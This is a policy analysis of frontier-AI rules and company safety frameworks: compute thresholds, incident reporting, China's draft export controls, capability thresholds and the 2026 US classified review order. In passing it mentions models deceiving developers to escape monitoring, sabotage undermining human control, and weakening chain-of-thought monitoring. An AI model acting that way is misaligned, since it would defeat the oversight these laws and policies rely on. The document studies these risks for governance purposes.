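SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A limited release such as Project Glasswing would probably count, because the partners were using Mythos Preview to repair their own software. Giving the same model to a contractor to test its safeguards would not count. A company that starts with selected customers therefore reaches California's release trigger before its public launch.

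Some of a large developer's duties apply before deployment. It must publish and follow a safety framework that covers risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. This reporting requirement is the clearest duty in American law that applies before anyone outside the company has the model. It is fairly weak, though, because the developer can set a different schedule if it is reasonable, and the summary covers only the assessments the developer chose to make.

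Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Some of these incidents could happen before release, for example if a model deceived its developer to escape monitoring. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. For a company that has just passed the revenue test, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with 3% under the EU Act.

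New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature first passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, which they did in early 2026. The amended act follows California's in most respects, including the 10^26 threshold, the $500 million revenue test, the published framework and the report at deployment. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

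The two states' laws still differ. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. But the amendment removed the only provision in either state that would have made release depend on how dangerous a model was. Developers in New York will now have to publish a report when they deploy a model, but the report's contents will not determine whether they can deploy it.

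Unlike the European Commission, neither state can designate a model that falls below the threshold. A developer has no duties under these acts for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if tests show that the model is unusually dangerous. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but changing them requires a new law.

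### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations. Under the decree, a system must also use the most advanced AI technology and carry risks that could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights to fall under the law. When the Act took effect, Korean officials said that no existing model met all the conditions.

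Korea's main safety duty depends less on release than California's or New York's does. A covered company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. In principle, this duty applies to a model that is still in training. Enforcement is very light. The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and a company that neglects the safety duty can be fined only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

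### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed export controls that use compute for a different purpose. In Announcement No. 48, they put forward 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, for China's catalogue of controlled technology exports. The catalogue has one list of technologies that nobody may export and a much longer list of restricted ones, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the previous version.

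The draft restricts the export of a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three tests: at least 10^26 operations of training compute, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on rankings or usage. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong 荣, 2026), a magazine article on the draft, applies these tests to current Chinese models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, which is below the parameter threshold, but it qualifies through its ranking.

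The top-ten test is unusual because it cannot go out of date the way a fixed number can. However, a model's status could change only because a foreign competitor launches a better one. Rankings and usage figures also tend to appear after release, so an unreleased model would have to be assessed mainly by the compute and parameter tests.

For AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, the draft sets thresholds of measured ability. By Rong's account, it would restrict an agent's planning technology if the agent can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing up the task and 90% success on the parts. Other thresholds are at least 60 agents working together and the use of at least 200 outside tools. A regulator would also have to specify the tasks, because a 90% success rate could describe a weak agent on easy tasks or a very strong one on hard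 tasks.

The transfer of technology out of China, rather than training or launch, triggers a company's duty. Since 16 October exporters have had to register before they sell ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let its owner come under foreign control. The requirement also covers transfers already under way. Rong traces this concern to Manus, an AI agent company that developed its product in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta then agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion, and Chinese regulators blocked the purchase in April 2026.

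The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) told journalists the same day that installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines would count as an export. Letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a hosted model, would not. The US Commerce Department took the opposite position in June on Anthropic's hosted models. China's position is also milder than some companies may have feared. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a reprinted news report, officials had discussed in July limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones.

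The draft is most lenient towards open releases. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers falls outside the controls, and a company that wants to open-source a restricted technology would get an automatic licence. The controls would therefore barely affect DeepSeek-V4-Pro or the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, while the closed ERNIE 5.0 gets no exemption. This leniency makes more sense as a way to keep valuable private technology under Chinese ownership than as mainly a way to contain dangerous models, since nobody can recall weights once they are public. The ministry also cites safety, and the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI.

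The consultation closed on 15 November 2026, and the ministry does not appear to have published a final catalogue since. The three tests therefore remain proposals. The registration requirement is already in force and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

Public release triggers China's main control on chatbots. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. A company that uses a model only internally does not have to file. The requirement applies regardless of compute, so small models need a filing too. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed their filings. The technical standard for the assessment deals mostly with content. For example, it requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions,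 and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

### The laws compared

| Law and status | Who is covered | Main duty and when it falls due | What begins earlier | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act; duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Models above 10^25 FLOP, unless the Commission accepts an exception; others it designates | Under the Code of Practice, a model report by market release | Notice within two weeks; safety framework four weeks later; tests during development | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
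| California SB 53; in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency report at or before deployment | Published framework; quarterly summaries on internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended; in force from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
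| South Korea AI Basic Act; in force since January 2026 | Systems at 10^26 FLOP that also meet conditions on technology and risk | Risk management throughout the system's life, with results sent to the ministry | The main duty itself | 30 million won, after a company ignores an order |
| US Executive Order 14110; revoked January 2025 | Models above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological data; large clusters | Reports once a company develops or plans such a model | The main duty itself | Set by the Defense Production Act |
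| China, Announcement No. 48; draft, with registration in force | For large models, any one of 10^26 FLOP, two trillion parameters or a global top-ten place | Permission before a restricted technology leaves China | Registration before a transfer, since October 2026 | None stated in the announcement |
| China, Interim Measures; in force since August 2023 | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion, at any size | Security assessment and filing before public release | None for purely internal use | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

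### Who counts the operations

None of these governments itself measures training compute. In the EU, the developer includes its own estimate in the model's documentation. The Commission's guidelines accept any reasonable method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true figure was slightly above 10^25.

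California requires less disclosure, because the transparency report under SB 53 has no entry for training compute. A developer that decides its model fell short of 10^26 operations does not have to show anyone the calculation. A company registering a technology transfer in China must also determine for itself whether the technology is on the list. Its registration describes the technology, its use, the recipient and the price.

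Regulators rely on developers for compute figures mainly because developers have most of the evidence. An outsider might guess a model's size or count the chips in a data centre, but would struggle to know how many of those chips worked on a particular model, how many runs failed, or how much compute went into synthetic data. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all depend on self-reported figures. None has an independent technical way to confirm a figure, check that a developer disclosed every relevant training run, or detect whether it split up its training to stay below a threshold.

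The law deters some misreporting. The European Commission can demand documents and fine a company that supplies incorrect or misleading ones. California protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations of the act, and a false compute figure would be hard to hide from the engineers who ran the training. These measures probably work well enough for a model far above the threshold, since a developer would have to conceal most of its work. They are weaker close to the threshold, where an honest choice about what to count can put a model above or below it.

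Even an accurate compute figure may understate a model's capability. *Beyond Training* lists four ways, which Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos first identified, to build a very capable model while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a trained model into a larger one, or let the finished model use more compute for each answer. California and New York partly address the first by counting the original training together with later fine-tuning. None of the laws counts the compute used for each answer. As an illustration, *Beyond Training* suggests that using more of it could cut the training needed for a given ability from 10^26 operations to 10^24.

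Ansari rates 20 hardware-based mechanisms for checking compute figures by how close they are to use, and finds that cloud providers' billing records are ready now. These records list which chips a customer used, for how long and with what networking, so a regulator could compare them with the developer's estimate. But each provider sees only its own customers, and a company that trains models in its own data centres, such as Google, has no outside supplier to bill it.

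Software can also distinguish AI training from other work by its patterns of power and network use. In one set of tests it was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against a company that disguises its training. An electricity meter alone provides less information. Training the open model BLOOM drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, and a climate simulation drawing the same power would produce the same reading.

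A counter on the chip would be the most direct check. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but they were designed for debugging, and an operator could access them through the chip's firmware. One proposed alternative would spread 10,000 small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. The chip has room for them, but no working prototypes exist. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. On that estimate, regulators could not rely on such counters before late 2031, even if chipmakers had started when he published in April 2026.

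## Capability thresholds in company policies

The laws use compute to identify models that might be dangerous, but they leave developers to decide which abilities are dangerous and at what level. Some developers were doing this before the laws existed. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists twelve companies that have them and includes capability thresholds among their common elements.

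### From a threat to a safeguard

Developers set a capability threshold by describing a threat, identifying the ability that would make it feasible, and choosing a level of that ability. They then test their models and put safeguards in place if they decide that one has reached the threshold. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI applied this process to the hacking ability of its model Astra.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the threat that a single attacker with a very capable model could break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own. OpenAI closely tracks a threat only if it could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The threat must also be new, meaning that people could not carry it out with the tools of 2021.

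Such attacks would become feasible if a model could find zero-days, flaws that a program's makers do not know about, and write working attacks on them. Zero-days are dangerous partly because they are scarce and defenders cannot predict them. A model that could find them on demand would end that scarcity.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model is "High" if, for example, it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is "Critical" if it can write working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets.

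OpenAI evaluates models in two stages. It first runs automated tests, with scores chosen in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. If a model reaches those scores, experts can examine it more closely. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would also get the most out of the model. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. In June, GPT-5.6 had not managed a complete attack by itself.

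OpenAI's leadership makes the decision on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 6 August the company concluded it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September, with more evidence, the company had concluded that the model was at that level.

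OpenAI added safeguards before the second finding. In August it moved tests into isolated environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of the model's weights. It also set up automated monitors for every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. The new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 3 September OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Selected organisations got it first and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), while only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities.

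The threshold changed what OpenAI did, but the company's response was milder than its framework suggests. For a Critical model, the framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company had also paused some training, including Astra's, after a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the breach.

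In OpenAI's defence, it had not yet found in August that Astra was Critical, and the halt lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, though OpenAI judges what is adequate. The framework also says that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. Constantin reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one, so the April 2025 version seems to remain in force. One of the new safeguards relies on monitors that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. InfoQ reports that OpenAI's own safety document describes a substantial decline in how well people can monitor that reasoning.

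### Where the companies set their thresholds

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. Google DeepMind uses "critical" levels for severe harm and lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
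|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | High: meaningful help to novices | Tracked and critical levels for help to groups with low or medium resources; also covers nuclear and radiological weapons |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Can stand in for the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would need | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes a biological one without human help | No separate level |
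| Cyberattack | None | High and Critical, as described for Astra | Critical level: enough help with major attacks to cause additional severe harm |
| Automated AI research | Replaces all the company's researchers at up to five times the cost, or doubles the pace of progress | High: as useful as a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace | Critical levels: progress well above historical rates; replacing any research team at similar cost |
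| Sabotage by the model itself | Could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely | Under research, no threshold | Tracked level: enough stealth and awareness of its situation to undermine human control |
| Manipulation | None | None since April 2025 | Exploratory critical level |

The companies agree most closely on biological weapons. A model that helps someone with little expertise make a known biological weapon would probably meet the first threshold in all three policies.

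The policies differ sharply on hacking. Anthropic's table has no threshold for it, although hacking was the reason Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April. The company seems to have based its best-known release decision of 2026 on a judgement outside its thresholds. A company can therefore act without a threshold, but an outsider reading the policy in March could not have predicted the decision.

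The thresholds for AI research sound similar but differ widely in how much acceleration they require. Anthropic's is a doubled pace of progress, defined as two years of normal progress in one. For example, if developers normally use three times as much compute each year and also become three times as efficient with it, "effective" compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in a year. At the doubled pace, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company whose pace had doubled would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's Critical one. Google DeepMind's threshold is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no multiple given.

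### What prompts a new evaluation

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required comprehensive testing after each fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of improvements made since initial training. The first version had set the interval at three months. The current policy has no compute trigger. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, a broad assessment of all its deployed models and its riskiest internal ones, every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

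OpenAI mainly uses release to decide when to assess a model. Its framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, and any change in how it offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, that makes the old assessment unreliable. It also covers major agents that only employees use, if they substantially advance the frontier, and small updates with unexpectedly large capability gains. OpenAI can test a model during training if its forecasts suggest a severe risk, but the framework doesn't require tests at fixed intervals or after a set amount of compute.

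Google DeepMind must fully assess a new model before its first external release, unless the release is low-risk and limited to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it runs a quicker check after each round of further training and repeats the full assessment only if the gains could undermine its earlier conclusion. To cover the time between assessments, it sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattack but not the critical level, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

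Fixed triggers have an advantage over a judgement that a model is "significantly more capable" than the last one, because a company can tell when it has missed them. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its policy page that it had completed a set of evaluations three days late. Some of its tests had also lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. In one field the tests had not been designed to show the safety margin that the policy required, a sixfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it responded partly by extending the interval between evaluations and dropping the fixed margin. Its reasons were sensible, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody could measure the margin with confidence.

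### Who decides, and what follows

At all three companies, insiders make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and any plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that elects directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must approve it too. The trust can also ask for an outside review.

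At OpenAI, leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Google DeepMind assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying it. The critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tracked levels but says the governance section is thin and outside accountability is limited.

The consequences of reaching a capability threshold depend on the company as much as on the threshold. At OpenAI, a model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards against misuse before release and adequate security during development. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

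Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches a critical level of capability needs a "safety case", a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For biological weapons, cyberattack and manipulation, a model's capability determines which safeguards on use it needs, but they are compulsory only for external release. The thresholds for AI research also apply to high-risk internal use, such as letting a model automate research, but none of these thresholds requires safeguards on use before development can continue. The framework separately recommends levels of protection against theft of model weights, with the strictest for a model that could replace a whole research team.

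Anthropic's table has two columns of consequences, one for what the company plans to do itself and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet both standards. For fully automated research, the industry standard is a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not use the model to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet that standard alone.

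*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written when the current version of the framework came out, praises its clearer structure but points out that it rarely specifies how sure the company must be that a safeguard works. The framework's phrase "sufficiently minimize" the risk can be read in many ways. Google DeepMind's "acceptable" level of risk is similarly vague.

### Safeguards as a precaution

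In the first important cases, companies acted because they could not show that a model was below a threshold. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards it had reserved for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out as it had for every earlier model. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed under the lower standard.

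Under ASL-3, classifiers began checking prompts and answers in real time to block help with such weapons, and vetted users could apply for exemptions. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers. It also tightened security around the model's weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its servers, so that a thief would need longer to copy them. Most of this was ready because Anthropic had published a plan for it seven months earlier, when it expected a later model to need it. This is probably the best evidence that capability thresholds can work, because the company knew roughly what to expect and prepared for it before test results required it.

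On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic made one part of the standard easier to meet by removing sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting around the classifiers, not theft by the few employees able to steal a model. The argument is plausible for biological weapons, but a standard does not constrain a company much if the company can edit it a week before having to meet it.

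OpenAI took the same precautionary approach with its High thresholds. In June 2025 it described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached High capability in biology. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks online, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the product had reached that level. The product launched with extra training to refuse dangerous requests and with always-on monitors. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced safeguards for High cyber capability with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, then extended them to GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model.

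A policy that applies safeguards unless tests show that an ability is absent shifts the burden of proof. The drawback is fairly small when the safeguard is a classifier that occasionally blocks a biology student. It would be much larger if the required response were to stop development.

In February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4 for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that its models would not pursue harmful goals of their own. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, and replaced the policy two weeks later.

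### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed that unilateral commitment.

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If Anthropic paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The policy says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. The second reason was that Anthropic had found lists of required controls for future models too rigid. It now prefers to state what a developer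 should be able to argue about a model's safety.

The new policy keeps two conditional commitments to delay. One applies if Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that meets its threshold for automated research, and the other applies if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. Neither applies when a close rival has poor safeguards, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic the most. In April the company added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

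Critics replied that a pledge to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, and that a company that will stop only if it is comfortably ahead, or if everyone else is behaving well, has promised very little about how it will act in a race. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, raised another objection in *Time*. He said a single threshold could work as a tripwire under the old policy. Without it, danger might grow a little with each model without ever prompting a response.

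If Anthropic's rivals were close behind and kept going, a long pause by Anthropic alone would probably have done little to slow the arrival of dangerous models. But the old pledge also gave employees, journalists and governments a definite commitment to hold the company to. Regular Risk Reports provide more information than the old policy did, but they don't replace that commitment.

### The first test of the new policy

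Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold for automated research in April and again in July, and acknowledged in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July revision, AI that greatly speeds up research does not meet the threshold if other sources of progress slow down so that the overall pace stays the same.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amended prospectus for the company's public offering, which based the finding on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". One day earlier, Anthropic had said in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the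 safety document is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading.

Declaring a threshold met on a forecast is a strength of the policy, because a test of the latest model would have given a later answer, possibly after the acceleration had begun. In response, Anthropic's plan calls for complete logs of all critical AI development, ambitious security research, systematic checks of how its models behave, and reports that at least one outside expert reviews. Some of this work was already complete. The plan also calls for an internal system that finds ways around Anthropic's safeguards better than the participants in its public bug bounties combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached a goal of this kind for its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons on 6 October, almost three months ahead of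 schedule.

The plan does not call for a pause. On 30 November, however, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause supports Anthropic's argument that it can still stop without a rule forcing it to. It also shows what the critics lost, because Anthropic can end this pause whenever it chooses, whereas a threshold with a fixed consequence would let outsiders say when a pause should begin and what should end it.

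### How laws rely on company policies

GovAI describes company policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The two state acts hold large developers to their published frameworks, so breaking a commitment that was once voluntary can now violate the law.

Under SB 53, a developer still chooses its own thresholds, tests and safeguards, and it can change them if it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. California could fine a company for ignoring its framework, but not for setting a threshold too high. The law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. The EU goes somewhat further because the Commission can ask whether a developer's measures are adequate, but signatories to the Code of Practice still define their own levels of risk.

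Legal force can also make vague wording more attractive to companies. A company that promises to test every three months violates its policy if it tests three days late, but a promise to test "as appropriate" is much harder to prove broken. Anthropic disclosed its lapses in 2024, when its policy was voluntary and an admission carried no legal penalty. A company's lawyers would probably be more cautious about such a disclosure now.

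The wording has already caused one dispute. OpenAI's framework lists safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues harmful goals of its own, among the requirements for large-scale internal use of a model rated High for hacking. But the accompanying description of the risk mentions models that can also act alone for long periods. After the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by leaving those safeguards out. OpenAI denied this, saying the requirement applied only to models with both abilities. To settle the matter, a regulator would have to interpret a document that OpenAI wrote and can change.

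Companies also separate their legal promises from their voluntary ones. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic likewise uses separate compliance documents where a law differs from its policy, for example in how it defines catastrophic risk. Separate documents make sense because SB 53 covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's own framework does. But a promise that appears only in a voluntary document may be hard to enforce, and companies have an incentive to put their most demanding promises there.

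## The US order of June 2026 and its classified threshold

Under Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a classified capability threshold, and developers choose whether to take part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether a model has reached one.

### What Section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order, which the White House issued on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to complete two tasks.

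The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmarking process, a standard set of secret tests, to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model that reaches a certain level on these tests becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA determines whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

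Read literally, the order has the director determine only the threshold and names nobody to decide on individual models. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a think tank response, Rosen and O’Brien assume that the director also decides on individual models. They are probably right, since no other official has that job.

The agencies also had to design the voluntary framework for government access before release. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, government access can begin up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".

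Section 3 therefore has two triggers. A capability threshold determines which models it covers, and a planned release determines when it applies to them. A model can cross the threshold months before anyone plans to release it, and its developer is not expected to do anything under the order during those months.

Under an earlier draft of the order, Axios reported in May, developers would have shared their models with the government at least 90 days before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 15 October. Under the final order, government access starts no earlier than 1 September, which is 30 days before the partner release and 44 days before the public one. Under the draft, it would have started by 17 July. The final order also sets a maximum period instead of a minimum, so a developer that offered the government two days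 of early access would still be within its wording.

The order does not specify what happens if the government finds a problem during those 30 days. Theo Bearman, an expert quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, wanted the framework to set clear expectations for how companies would act on such findings before release. Press accounts of the finished framework do not describe any such expectations.

### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

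The order's denial of any licensing requirement, in Section 3(c), applies only to Section 3. Officials cannot use that section as the basis for a licence, but they keep their other powers. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic.

The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the scheme stops short of formal licensing and warns that it could leave gaps if major developers stay out. Advocates of licensing also don't think the order created it. *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, calls for mandatory vetting to determine whether frontier models are safe to release.

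Critics from different political camps call the scheme licensing in practice. They include the liberal Center for American Progress and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Conner (2026) uses the same label in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare.

Their case depends more on the order's context than on its text. The law firm Spencer Fane argues that the June directive made the voluntary framework coercive because violating the directive carried criminal penalties. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request. A third argument would hold even without those events. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, points out that voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become expected practice, so a company that stays out may face informal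 pressure and damage to its reputation.

On balance, the order works much like a licence when combined with export controls, though it is not one by itself. A developer can legally refuse the review, but refusing looks risky after the June shutdown. A source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces".

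The best evidence against the critics would be a case in which a developer refused the review, released a covered model anyway and suffered no consequences. No such case seems to be public, and outsiders would struggle to recognise one because the government has not said which models are covered or which developers take part.

The order gives developers fewer procedural protections than a licensing law usually would. Such a law usually gives an applicant a written standard, a deadline, reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal. Under section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer whose review ran past 30 days could not sue under the order to end the review.

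### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the administration had completed the framework by its 1 August deadline. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and various smaller companies.

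It is less clear which companies have joined. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026), but the White House announced no agreements afterwards, according to Campus Technology (*White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

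Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on the meetings, who told Axios that it defines a covered model as a closed-source system with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that poses a "national security risk", without clearly defining either term. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, the company's own employees have limited access to it, and detailed logs record who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

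One source described this definition to Axios as the government telling companies, in effect, "you know what I mean". It isn't clear how the definition fits with the NSA's classified threshold. Perhaps companies use the loose wording to judge when to contact the government, and the secret tests then determine whether the model is covered, which would be workable. Or officials may decide case by case, as they did with GPT-5.6.

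Officials did not let the companies at the August meeting scan or photograph the final document, so even they are essentially relying on memory for its wording.

| Part of the scheme | Status | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests | Classified | The agencies; they may share assessments with developers and researchers |
| Threshold | Classified | The agencies, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
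| Framework for reviews | Unclassified but unpublished | Officials, and companies at the briefings |
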